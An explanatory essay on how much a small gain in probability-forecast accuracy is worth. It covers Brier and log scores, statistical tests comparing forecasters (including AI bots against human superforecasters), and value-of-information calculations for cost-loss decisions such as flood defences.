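# What a small gain in forecast accuracy is worth when outcomes are mostly noise

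## What a small accuracy gain is and how it is measured

A probability forecast assigns an event a number between 0 and 1, such as a 30% chance of rain tomorrow or a 60% chance that the home team wins. Weather services, bookmakers, insurers and doctors produce or rely on these forecasts. In many of these fields, chance decides so much of the outcome that the best possible forecaster would be only slightly more accurate than a good one. The same small gain in accuracy can be useless to one person and earn another a fortune. To see why, we first need a way to measure the gain.

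A forecaster's probabilities should at least be calibrated, meaning that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. But calibration alone is easy to achieve. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) points out that New York has rain or snow on about 121 days a year, so someone who says "33%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. A useful forecaster also has to give higher probabilities to wet days than to dry ones.

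### Scores and the ceiling

The Brier score combines both qualities in one figure. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

Anyone who gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads scores 0.25 on every toss, and nobody can do better on average. If the home team in a football match has exactly a 60% chance of winning, given everything anyone could find out before kick-off, a perfect forecaster says 60%. Over many such matches, she scores 0.16 six times in ten and 0.36 four times in ten, which averages 0.24. Someone who knows nothing about either team and says 50% scores 0.25, so the perfect forecaster's average is better by only 0.01.

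In general, if the true chance is p and the forecaster says q, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term is noise that no forecaster can remove. The second is the forecaster's error about the chance, and it is zero only when q equals p. Exaggerating therefore makes the expected score worse: a forecaster who gives 90% for the 60:40 match has an expected score of 0.33, compared with 0.25 for saying 50%. Scores that are best on average only when the forecaster gives the true chance are called "strictly proper" (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*). If the score used the absolute gap between forecast and outcome instead of the squared gap, a forecaster would do best by rounding every 60% up to 100%, a result set as an exercise in the teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026).

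The score is named after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau, who wanted a measure that would stop forecasters from "playing the system" by choosing the forecast that would score well over the one they believed. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added up the squared gaps for both rain and no rain, so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice the modern ones. His ten sample forecasts scored 0.19, against 0.42 for saying 30% every time, or 0.095 and 0.21 on the modern scale. Some authors still use the older form, so a reader comparing gains across sources has to check which one they mean.

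The main alternative is the log score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. Near 50% it behaves much like the Brier score. With natural logarithms, the coin scores 0.693 and the perfectly forecast 60:40 match averages 0.673. The two scores differ much more on confident errors. A forecaster who says 99% and is wrong gets a Brier score of 0.98 and a log score of 4.6. At 99.9% the Brier score is barely higher, but the log score is 6.9, and for a wrong forecast of 100% it is infinite. Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score. Waghmare and Ziegel also note that two proper scores can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data, so anyone who reports a gain needs to say which score they used.

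The predictability ceiling is the best average score any forecaster could reach with the information obtainable before the event. Lower Brier scores are better, so on that measure the ceiling is the lowest reachable number. It is 0.25 for the coin and 0.24 for the 60:40 match. *Calibrating sufficiently* (Tasche, 2021) defines it as the average of p(1 − p), where p is the chance of the event given all the observable information. The ceiling therefore depends on the available information as well as the type of event, so a new weather satellite shifts it.

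Outside games of chance, nobody can determine the ceiling on accuracy directly, but people can observe how well the best available forecasters do. *Combining Machine Learning and Human Experts to Predict Match Outcomes in Football* (2020) puts bookmakers' rate of picking the right result at around 74% in basketball, 67% in American football, 61% in baseball and only 54% in soccer, where draws add a third possible result. Bookmakers have money at stake, so they are presumably fairly close to the ceiling, but these figures show only that it is at least this high.

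Forecasts near the limit of achievable accuracy differ very little in score. In a forecasting contest on the 64 matches of the 2010 soccer World Cup, giving equal probabilities to win, draw and loss would have scored 0.333 on a three-way version of the Brier score. The winner, who describes the contest in *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), scored 0.298. The runner-up, who simply used bookmakers' odds, scored 0.002 worse.

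### Markets against simple models

Goel and colleagues, then at Yahoo! Research, studied how much accuracy the best forecasting methods add over crude ones. They tested prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs, so that the price serves as a forecast. Earlier work had mostly asked whether markets beat polls and models. Goel and colleagues measured the size of the difference, using over 7,000 National Football League (NFL) games, nearly 20,000 Major League Baseball games and about 100 films.

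The American football comparison covered six methods: two betting markets, two polls and two statistical models. The markets were Las Vegas and the Irish exchange TradeSports. In one poll, people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, earned three cents per prediction, and the forecast was the average answer of those who called themselves confident. The other poll averaged 1.4 million predictions from Probability Sports, an online contest with cash prizes. The baseline model gave the home team a 58% chance of winning in every game. The win-loss model started from the same 58% and added half the difference between the two teams' winning percentages over their last 16 games. It had three parameters and used no data on injuries, weather or quarterbacks.

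| Method | Calibration error | Discrimination | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas market | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| TradeSports market | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| Probability Sports poll | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Win-loss model | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Mechanical Turk poll | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| Baseline model | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.49 |

The last column is the square root of the Brier score, so the methods' Brier scores range from roughly 0.21 to 0.24. Discrimination is the spread of actual winning rates across games that received different forecasts. It is zero for the baseline, which gives every game the same forecast.

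The researchers also used the methods to predict the final margin. The markets had a root-mean-square error of 13.3 points, and the baseline had one of 14.5. The win-loss model's error was only 0.4 points, or 3%, higher than the markets', and the Probability Sports poll's was 1% higher. The markets did not seem to leave out any obvious information, since a regression that corrected the Las Vegas point spread for the identity of the two teams had the same error, 13.3, as the spread by itself.

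The errors were even closer together in baseball, at 0.49 for both the market and the win-loss model and 0.50 for the baseline. For films, the study compared predictions of the logarithm of opening-weekend revenue. The Hollywood Stock Exchange, a play-money market, had an error of 0.65. The error was 0.69 for a model that used only the number of screens and the volume of web searches, and 1.90 for a baseline that predicted $8.1 million for every film.

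Goel and colleagues concluded that returns to information diminish very steeply, with two or three parameters capturing nearly all the predictive power, and that there may be "rather severe limits to prediction". They doubted that differences of a few per cent would matter in politics, policy or business, where the events of interest are infrequent and a forecast is only one part of a decision. They allowed for exceptions such as high-frequency trading, and Goel granted in a 2010 blog post, which shares the paper's title, *Prediction Without Markets*, that small differences may matter in some applications. His co-author Daniel Reeves still holds the paper's main view. In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (AGI Friday, 2026), he calls the markets' advantage "razor thin" and compares most forecasting to predicting next month's weather.

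The blogger Scott Alexander, who thinks AI forecasters will more likely than not end up far ahead of the best humans, compares the gains with each other rather than with the total error in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* Going from the baseline to the win-loss model, which adds knowledge of which teams are playing and how good they are, cuts the error by 0.8 points. Going on to the market cuts it by another 0.4. The market therefore adds half as much as knowing the teams does, which does not seem trivial. The gain looks small as a percentage only because the total error is mostly noise that no method can remove. Sports leagues create this noise deliberately, using salary caps and draft systems to keep teams even, because few people would watch games with predictable results.

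His arithmetic is correct, and it also holds in squared errors, the natural unit for the Brier score, where the market's step is again a little under half the size of the first. The original paper had already addressed the point about even contests by recalculating the errors only for games between a winning team and a losing one. In those games the baseline's error rose to 15.1 points, while the win-loss model's was 13.5 and Las Vegas's was 13.2. So close games weren't hiding a large market advantage, but this doesn't settle what to divide the advantage by.

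Films are harder for Alexander. He replies that the simple model already separates the art-house release from the blockbuster, which is true, but in squared terms that model removes about 87% of the baseline's error and the market only another 1.5% or so. Here the diminishing returns are real. (Though the number of screens is arguably a forecast in itself, since cinemas book screens for films that they expect to fill.)

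Alexander also observes that the best human forecasts beat always saying 50% by about 0.04 Brier points in the sports data and 0.13 on Metaculus, where most questions concern geopolitics. He infers that world events are more predictable than games. That is probably true, but part of the difference may reflect the choice of questions. If only one event in ten on a list comes true, a forecaster who gives every event a 10% chance scores 0.09, which is 0.16 better than always saying 50%, even though she has not distinguished likely events from unlikely ones.

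### From a gain in score to a revision in probability

The two sides agree on the numbers but disagree about what to divide the gain by. A percentage of the total error is a poor unit because the total is mostly noise, which is the same for everyone. A better unit is how far the new forecast moves the probabilities. A gain in Brier score can be converted exactly into this distance.

Suppose the old forecast q and the new forecast p are both calibrated, and the new forecaster uses all the information behind q plus something extra. The accuracy gain is the improvement in average score when p replaces q, and it follows from these assumptions in a few steps.

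- A calibrated forecaster who says p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p). The gain is therefore the average of q(1 − q) minus the average of p(1 − p).
- Both sets of forecasts have the same overall average, namely the overall frequency of the event. The plain q and p cancel, which leaves the average of p² minus the average of q².
- Among all the cases where the old forecast was q, the new forecasts scatter above and below q but average out to q. When numbers scatter around their mean, the average of their squares exceeds the square of the mean by the average squared deviation. Here that deviation is p − q.

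So the Brier gain equals the average of (p − q)², the average squared revision. Tasche gives a formal proof. In the football example, replacing a flat 50% forecast with 60% for half the matches and 40% for the rest makes every revision 10 percentage points. The average squared revision is therefore 0.01, which matches the drop in Brier score from 0.25 to 0.24.

| Brier gain | Typical revision |
|---|---|
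| 0.0001 | 1 percentage point |
| 0.0004 | 2 percentage points |
| 0.0025 | 5 percentage points |
| 0.01 | 10 percentage points |
| 0.04 | 20 percentage points |

Because of the square root, gains that look negligible in the score can correspond to revisions that a person would notice. "Typical" here means the root-mean-square, and very different patterns of revision can have the same value. For example, a gain of 0.0004 could come from moving every forecast by 2 percentage points, or from moving one forecast in 100 by 20 points and leaving the rest unchanged.

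The conversion also helps settle the argument about the NFL, because the gap described as "only 3% more accurate" also moves the probability by nearly ten points in a typical game. For calibrated forecasts, the gain is the difference between the squares of the two discrimination figures. For Las Vegas and the win-loss model, these squares are 0.17² and 0.14², which gives a gain of about 0.009 and a typical revision of between 8 and 11 points, allowing for rounding. This assumes that the betting odds already reflect the teams' records, which seems safe.

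The identity can fail in two ways, both common in practice. The first is poor calibration in the new forecast. Suppose the true chances are 60% and 40% and the old forecast was a flat 50%. A new forecaster who overreacts and says 70% and 30% has revised by 20 points, so the identity implies a gain of 0.04. Her actual gain is zero, because her forecasts are still 10 points from the true chances. A forecaster who underreacts and says 55% and 45% gains 0.0075, three times her squared revision.

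Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, apply the same identity to one person's beliefs over time and use it to test rationality. If she updates correctly, the squared movement in her beliefs should, on average, equal the fall in her uncertainty. The beliefs of over three thousand forecasters of geopolitical events moved about 20% too much by this test. For prices on the betting exchange Betfair, the two quantities were close to equal once very rapid fluctuations were removed. Inferring a human forecaster's gain from the size of her revisions will therefore tend to overstate it.

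The calculation still holds when the old forecast is poorly calibrated, but part of the gain can then come from fixing the calibration. In a worked example from Kolassa's *The Brier score and its decomposition*, a forecaster has a Brier score of 0.199, of which 0.012 comes from miscalibration. A quarter of the events he called impossible happened. Correcting his probabilities would lower his score by that 0.012, equivalent to revisions of about 11 percentage points, without any new information about the events.

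The identity also fails when the new forecaster ignores information that the old one used. Suppose the home team's chance starts at 50%, good or bad injury news moves it up or down by 10 points, and the weather independently does the same. One forecaster follows only the injuries and another only the weather. Both say 60% or 40%, both are calibrated, and both score 0.24. Yet they disagree by 20 points in half of all matches, so switching from one to the other produces large revisions and no gain. A forecaster who used both would score 0.23. Two good forecasters who often disagree may each know something that the other doesn't, and in that case combining their forecasts helps more than choosing the better forecaster.

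When the conditions hold, a Brier gain equals the average squared size of the revisions, which is also their value to an unusual user who is paid by Brier score. Other users value the same revisions differently. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, consider a person with two options who switches from one to the other at 50%. News that moves her from 49% to 90% changes her choice and is worth a good deal, but news that moves her from 51% to 90% is worth nothing to her, though the revision is nearly as large, because she would have made the same choice anyway. A gain of 0.0004 means that her probabilities typically move by 2 points, and such a move has value to her only if it crosses 50%.

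## Checking that a gain is real

Over a short run, a forecaster who is better by 0.01 will often score worse than her rival, because luck in the outcomes moves both scores by much more than that. The standard check is a paired comparison, in which both forecasters are scored on the same questions and one score is subtracted from the other on each question. The mean of these differences is the estimated gain, and its standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of questions. If the gain is more than about twice its standard error, luck alone would rarely produce such a large lead, and statisticians call the gain significant at the 5% level.

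Comparing forecasters on the same questions removes much of the noise. Suppose one forecaster gives an event an 80% chance and another gives it 85%. The first gets a Brier score of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and the second gets 0.02 or 0.72. The outcome changes each score by at least 0.6, but it changes the difference between them by only 0.1.

### How many questions it takes

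Setting the ratio equal to 2 and solving for the number of questions gives

number of questions = (2 × standard deviation of the difference / gain)²

With a standard deviation of 0.1 and a gain of 0.01, the formula gives 400 questions. These values fit the football example. Saying 60% instead of 50% improves the score by 0.09 when the favourite wins and worsens it by 0.11 when the favourite loses, so the standard deviation is just under 0.1. For events near 50%, the standard deviation is about as large as the typical revision, and the gain is the square of that revision, so the formula reduces to 4 divided by the gain.

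| Brier gain | Typical revision | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 20 percentage points | 100 |
| 0.01 | 10 percentage points | 400 |
| 0.0025 | 5 percentage points | 1,600 |
| 0.0004 | 2 percentage points | 10,000 |
| 0.0001 | 1 percentage point | 40,000 |

Even these question counts are too low to confirm a gain reliably. With 400 questions, a real gain of 0.01 passes the test only about half the time, since the measured gain is as likely to fall below the true value as above it. An 80% chance of passing takes nearly twice as many questions. The table also applies only if the better forecaster knows everything the other one knows. If she doesn't, the same gain takes more questions to confirm.

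*Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, from the forecasting platform Metaculus, reaches a similar conclusion by simulation. It compares a forecaster who knows the true probabilities with others whose forecasts contain random errors. With 100 questions, even a fairly large difference in skill was statistically significant less than half the time. A forecaster who was off by 6.5 percentage points on average beat the perfect one in about a quarter of 50-question contests.

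All of this assumes that the questions are independent. If the differences on every pair of questions have a correlation of r, n questions carry as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. When r is 0.1, a hundred questions count as about nine, and the total stays below ten however many questions are added.

Repeated forecasts of the same event are an extreme case because they all share one outcome. *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* compares the prediction market Polymarket with "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, on the interest-rate decisions of four central banks. It comes from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts. Over 1,756 daily forecasts, the superforecasters averaged 0.135 and Polymarket 0.159. But each bank makes only about eight scheduled decisions a year, so the forecasts cover far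 fewer outcomes. A safer test would average the differences within each meeting and treat each meeting as one observation.

### Sixteen Senate races

The US elections of November 2026 show how little we can conclude from a small set of events. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives average Brier scores of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket, based on forecasts for 16 races from the day before the vote. Those scores assumed that the Democrat Mary Peltola would win in Alaska. She did so two weeks later, as Hanson reported in *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip* (2026).

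Six races account for most of the 0.015 lead. Democrats won all six.

| Race | Superforecasters' chance for the winner | Polymarket's chance for the winner | Contribution to the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 52% | 43% | 0.006 |
| South Carolina | 30% | 26% | 0.004 |
| Ohio | 85% | 74% | 0.003 |
| Michigan | 84% | 75% | 0.002 |
| Kansas | 55% | 53% | 0.001 |
| Alaska | about 68% | about 73% | −0.002 |

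(The Alaska percentages follow from the scores that Good Judgment gave for a win by either candidate.)

Iowa was close to a coin flip, and if the Democrat had lost there, the superforecasters' lead would have shrunk to about 0.004. If the Democrat in South Carolina had lost too, as both sources expected, Polymarket would have finished narrowly ahead. The lead also depended on which day's forecasts were used. A week earlier, Polymarket gave the Kansas winner a 38% chance, and the superforecasters gave 52%. Using those forecasts would have raised Kansas's contribution to the lead from 0.001 to about 0.010.

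If the superforecasters' probabilities were exactly right, their expected lead would be the average squared gap between the two sets of forecasts. The six races in the table contribute about 0.002 to that average, and smaller disagreements elsewhere might double it. So even on the assumption most favourable to the superforecasters' numbers, most of the 0.015 lead was luck, and confirming the expected lead would take something like a thousand independent races. These 16 races weren't independent. Democrats did well across the country, ending with 56 seats, and the superforecasters had given them a higher chance than the other forecasts did in five of the six races, so a single national swing improved the superforecasters' relative score in several races at once.

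Other forecasters made their own rankings from the same elections. Morris (2026), in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster*, reports that his site FiftyPlusOne's Senate forecasts ranked second on the probabilities for individual races, but first on a measure that used vote shares and control of the chamber.

### AI against human forecasters

Metaculus also runs FutureEval, a series of tournaments in which AI bots and ten professional forecasters answer the same questions, and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, where a point is a hundredth of a unit of log score. If the two teams were equally good, the chance of a gap at least this large in either direction would be 0.935 (the p-value). Metaculus' *FutureEval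 Spring Results* gives the intervals for the earlier seasons.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 (implied by the p-value) |

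The bots have clearly improved. Their score rose by nearly 19 points between Q2 2025 and spring 2026, which is about four standard errors. The professionals' remaining lead is much harder to confirm. In Q2 2025 their lead was large enough to detect with about 17 questions. The spring contest had 99 shared questions, and its interval implies a standard deviation of about 18 points, so confirming a lead of 1.25 points would take around 840 questions. Confirming a lead of 0.26 points would take nearly 20,000, or about 200 seasons with 99 questions each.

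The other main comparison is ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Half its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for the top system (Cassi AI's), 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions.

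A week later, Good Judgment objected that the human forecasts dated from July 2024, so the institute was comparing steadily improving AI systems with people's performance two years earlier. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that these superforecasters worked largely alone, with little updating, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute had itself warned that the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. The median of many people's forecasts already captures some of the benefit of a team, which weakens the objection about working alone. Good Judgment also cited the professionals' large leads on Metaculus, where the human forecasts are recent. That argument became much weaker in September, when Wilson (2026) published the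 spring result in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*.

The institute promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. In mid-November, after talking to people at the institute, Alexander (2026) still relied on the July result when he wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters "equal or beat" top humans.

ForecastBench also departs from the paired procedure. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a reanalysis of the benchmark's data, found that the superforecasters' market score rests on 57 questions from a single round, while the AI systems answered up to 3,076 questions from other rounds, with none in common. To compensate, the institute subtracts the market price's Brier score on each question. After this adjustment, Cassi's system beat the market by 0.0220 and the superforecasters beat it by 0.0173. Cassi's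 lead over the superforecasters is therefore 0.0047, which is less than half the standard error of about 0.012 implied by the intervals that Dominus reports.

### Finding a gain that isn't there

Anyone who tests many models and reports the best will usually have an impressive result. Among 20 models that are exactly as good as the benchmark, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass a 5% test, if the tests are independent. Metaculus's *Can AI Outpredict Humans?* gives the same warning about comparing individual bots with the professionals. FutureEval avoids the problem by choosing its bot team using a separate set of questions, so the luck that gets a bot onto the team doesn't carry over into the comparison with humans.

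Dominus compared 527 sets of forecasts on ForecastBench with the market price. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better. Without the correction, only Cassi's system and the superforecasters were significantly better, and chance alone would have produced about two such results among the entries that might have had no edge. Dominus argues that the correction is unnecessary for these two because other people had singled them out beforehand. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, whom the institute chose as its reference group from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi's system, which drew attention because it had topped the same leaderboard on much of the same data.

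Comparing forecasters who answered different questions can mislead, even when the scores come from one leaderboard. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* put the superforecasters at 80.3 on the market questions, on a scale where 100 is perfect. By August their score had fallen to 75.6, although their forecasts hadn't changed. Dominus traced the fall to the scale, which depends on the average difficulty of all the questions in the pool.

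In a backtest, a model forecasts events that have already happened. Researchers get thousands of questions without waiting, but the answers can leak. The model may have learned them in training, or a search may return an article with an early date that contains later information. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of claims that AI had matched humans, discusses a backtest of 177 questions in which a language model scored 0.0934 and the human crowd 0.0952. The review considers leakage plausible and points out that the model was ahead only after the researchers had recalibrated its forecasts, which they did not do for the crowd's. The result did not replicate on other questions. The sample was also far too small, since detecting a gain of 0.0018 takes about 12,000 questions when the standard deviation is 0.1.

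### Too small to detect or too small to matter

"No significant difference" can easily be mistaken for "no difference". Metaculus reported that in Q4 2024 the professionals led the top bot by 8.9 points over 122 questions, with a p-value of 0.079, so the lead was large but narrowly missed statistical significance. One reader of the report said they had at first taken this to mean that bots were almost as good as professionals, and pointed out that a study with a single question would also have found no significant difference.

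To show that two forecasters are practically equal, you have to choose the smallest gap that would matter and check that the whole interval lies inside it. Two points would be a sensible margin for FutureEval, because near 50% it corresponds to a difference of about 0.01 in Brier score, roughly the betting market's lead over the simple win-loss model in American football. With the spring season's standard deviation, getting an interval that narrow would take about 330 shared questions, even if the teams were exactly equal. The actual interval reached almost to a five-point lead for the professionals, so Metaculus was right to caution against reading the result as a tie.

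The number of questions needed to detect a gain doesn't determine what the gain is worth. In a comment on the simulation study, a reader suggested that if 100 questions can't separate two forecasters, the difference might not matter. The author, defending Metaculus, replied that being consistently off by 10 percentage points does matter, and that standard tests still have trouble detecting it. Conversely, a researcher with hundreds of thousands of resolved forecasts can establish a gain of 0.0001 beyond reasonable doubt, but that gain may be useless to someone making a single decision.

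## Valuing a gain for a single high-stakes choice

Suppose a government can spend $400 million on flood defences that would prevent $1 billion of damage if an extreme flood came in the next ten years. Building them is the better choice if the probability of that flood is above 40%. The defences would prevent $300 million of damage on average if the probability were 30%, which is less than they cost, and $500 million if it were 50%.

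Meteorologists call this the cost-loss problem. Someone who can pay C to avoid a loss of L should pay if the probability of the event exceeds C/L, the decision threshold. L includes only the avoidable loss, because damage that paying wouldn't prevent doesn't affect the choice. *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts*, from the US weather and oceans agency NOAA, notes that people with large losses relative to the cost of protection should act even when the event is unlikely.

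The same reasoning works when the options don't divide neatly into a cost and a loss. *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) gives an example in which carrying an umbrella on a dry day is 2 units worse than leaving it at home, and being caught in the rain without one is 3 units worse than having it. The threshold is the harm of acting needlessly divided by the sum of the two harms, which is 2/5, or 40%. The same formula gives 40% for the flood defences, because building them needlessly wastes $400 million and failing to build them when the flood comes costs an extra $600 million.

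### When a forecast is worth nothing

In 1966 Ronald Howard asked how much a company bidding for a contract should pay a clairvoyant who knows the lowest rival bid. His answer was the company's expected profit if it hears from the clairvoyant before choosing its bid, minus its expected profit if it has to choose without that information. An imperfect forecast can be valued the same way. Its value of information is the expected improvement in a decision's result from having the forecast before choosing.

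Suppose the government now puts the chance of a flood at 30%, and a new team of forecasters will move that to 25% or 35% with equal probability. The team's Brier gain is 0.0025, which is respectable, but the forecast is worth nothing to the government because it won't build in either case. If the starting estimate is 38%, the same team will move it to 33% or 43%. At 43%, building saves $30 million on average compared with not building. The estimate has a one-in-two chance of moving to 43%, so the forecast is worth $15 million.

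De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, prove in general that information has positive value if and only if it might make a choice that is currently best no longer best.

These values assume that the new forecast is calibrated. The earlier forecaster says 70% and 30% when the true chances are 60% and 40%. A user with $1 billion at stake and a threshold of 65% will act whenever she hears 70%, although the true chance is below her threshold. Each such decision costs her $50 million on average, so she loses an average of $25 million per forecast by relying on this forecaster. Users also have to know how far to trust a forecast. *What is the true value of forecasts?* models people who learn this from experience, and finds that they benefit less from a forecast than the cost-loss calculation implies. Someone making a single large choice may have no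 experience with the forecaster.

### What a typical revision is worth

New forecasts rarely come in just two sizes. A more realistic assumption is that the revision follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on the old forecast, which works well as long as the probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. The value then depends on three numbers:

- K is the change in payoff per unit of probability. For the flood defences it is $1 billion, because each extra percentage point makes building $10 million more attractive.
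- s is the typical revision, in the root-mean-square sense.
- z is the distance from the old forecast to the threshold, divided by s.

If the old forecast is below the threshold, the government gains nothing from a revision that stays below it. A revision that goes above it is worth K times the amount by which it overshoots. Averaging these gains over the bell curve gives

value = K × s × [φ(z) − z(1 − Φ(z))]

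where φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z and 1 − Φ(z) is the area under the curve to the right of z. The formula also holds when the old forecast is above the threshold, in which case the value comes from cancelling a project that no longer looks worthwhile.

The part in square brackets is called the unit normal loss integral. *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem* (Bickel, 2008) credits the solution to Robert Schlaifer's 1959 work. Analysts still use the integral to value information in health technology assessment and clinical prediction, according to *Closed-Form Solution of the Unit Normal Loss Integral in 2 Dimensions* (Lee, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi, 2023).

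With K at $1 billion and s at 2 percentage points, K × s is $20 million. The bracket is 0.40 at the threshold, 0.083 one typical revision away and 0.0085 two away. The forecast is therefore worth about $8 million to a government at its threshold, $1.7 million at 2 points away, $170,000 at 4 points and $1 at 10 points.

The value of the gain also depends on how the revisions are distributed. The table compares the bell curve with two other patterns that have the same Brier gain of 0.0004.

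| Distance from the threshold | Bell curve, typically 2 points | Always 2 points up or down | One forecast in 100 moves 20 points up or down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | $8.0 million | $10 million | $1.0 million |
| 2 points | $1.7 million | 0 | $900,000 |
| 4 points | $170,000 | 0 | $800,000 |
| 6 points | $7,600 | 0 | $700,000 |
| 10 points | $1 | 0 | $500,000 |

A government close to its threshold should prefer a forecaster who makes many small corrections. A government further away gains almost nothing from small corrections, so it should look for a forecaster who occasionally makes a large one.

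Sometimes the government has to commission the forecast before it knows the threshold. If the builders' quote could be anywhere from $360 million to $440 million, the threshold could be anywhere from 36% to 44%. For a government that puts the chance of a flood at 40%, the bell-curve forecast is then worth about $2.5 million on average. If the government could wait for the quote before ordering the forecast, it would avoid paying for one that turns out to be useless.

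Bickel applies the formula to a choice where the uncertain quantity is money instead of a probability. An oil company expects a well to earn $10 million, with a standard deviation of $20 million, and it can buy a seismic survey for $2 million. The correlation between the survey results and the well's true value is 0.5. The formula puts the survey's value at $0.83 million, about a fifth of the $3.96 million that knowing the true value would be worth. The survey is worth so little because the well already looks like a good investment, and only a fairly bad result would stop the company from drilling. A manager who assumed that a correlation of 0.5 made the survey half as good as knowing the true value might wrongly conclude that it was worth about its price. If the well's expected profit were zero, leaving the company indifferent about drilling, the same survey would be worth $4 million.

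These figures assume that the company cares only about its average profit. If it is moderately risk-averse, as in Bickel's example, the value of perfect information rises from $3.96 million to $4.90 million. The risk makes the well less attractive by the equivalent of a $2 million cut in expected profit, and this moves the decision closer to the threshold. The survey's value also rises, to about $1.26 million, but remains below its price.

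### The first scrap of information

The typical revision is the square root of the Brier gain, so the value for a decision-maker at the threshold is about 0.4 × K × √gain. Quadrupling the gain therefore only doubles the value. The pattern is very different further from the threshold. The table again uses $1 billion and the bell curve.

| Brier gain | Typical revision | Value at the threshold | Value 4 points away |
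|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1 percentage point | $4.0 million | $71 |
| 0.0004 | 2 percentage points | $8.0 million | $170,000 |
| 0.0025 | 5 percentage points | $20 million | $6.0 million |
| 0.01 | 10 percentage points | $40 million | $23 million |

At the threshold, a gain of 0.0001 is worth $4 million, but adding another 0.0001 to a gain of 0.01 is worth only about $200,000. Four points from the threshold, a gain of 0.0001 is worth almost nothing, and quadrupling the gain to 0.0004 multiplies its value by about 2,400.

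The last column illustrates a result by the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz. In 1984 they gave conditions under which the value per unit of information approaches zero as the amount of information does. Under those conditions, if more information eventually becomes useful, its value must rise at an increasing rate over some range. *Free Information Acquisition* (2023) explains that weak signals hardly change a person's beliefs, so they don't change her choice unless she was already indifferent between her options.

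Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, set out the theorem's two main conditions and extend it to cases with infinitely many states and signals, which require some further technical assumptions. The first condition is that the probabilities of the signals change smoothly as the amount of information rises from zero. The second is that the decision-maker has a best choice that shifts only gradually as information increases, so that with almost no information she should do almost the same thing whatever the signal.

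A decision-maker at the threshold violates the second condition. One of Chade and Schlee's examples is in effect an even-money bet on an event with a 50% chance, where the bettor can stake anything up to a dollar. With no information, every stake is equally good. With any hint, however weak, she should stake the whole dollar if the hint is favourable and nothing if it isn't. Her best stake therefore changes abruptly, and the value of the hint is proportional to its strength even when the hint is very weak.

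For everyone else, the theorem affects how to buy forecasts. Suppose forecasters charge $100,000 for each percentage point of typical revision. A government 4 points from its threshold would pay $100,000 for a 1-point forecast worth $71, or $200,000 for a 2-point forecast worth $170,000. A 5-point forecast would cost $500,000 and be worth $6 million, so the government should buy either a lot of accuracy or none. Chade and Schlee show that measuring the information in different units doesn't remove this problem, because you have to convert the cost into the new units too.

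Many large decisions involve more than two options. De Lara and Gossner consider someone who can buy any amount of insurance but has to pay a fixed fee if she buys any. If she thinks a loss is unlikely, she buys none, and slightly better information is worthless to her. If she is exactly undecided about whether to insure, the information's value is proportional to the size of the revision to her estimate. If she is already insured, the value is proportional to the square of the revision, because a small revision calls for only a small change in cover, and she would lose very little by not making it. For the insured buyer, the value of a small accuracy gain is therefore roughly proportional to the Brier gain.

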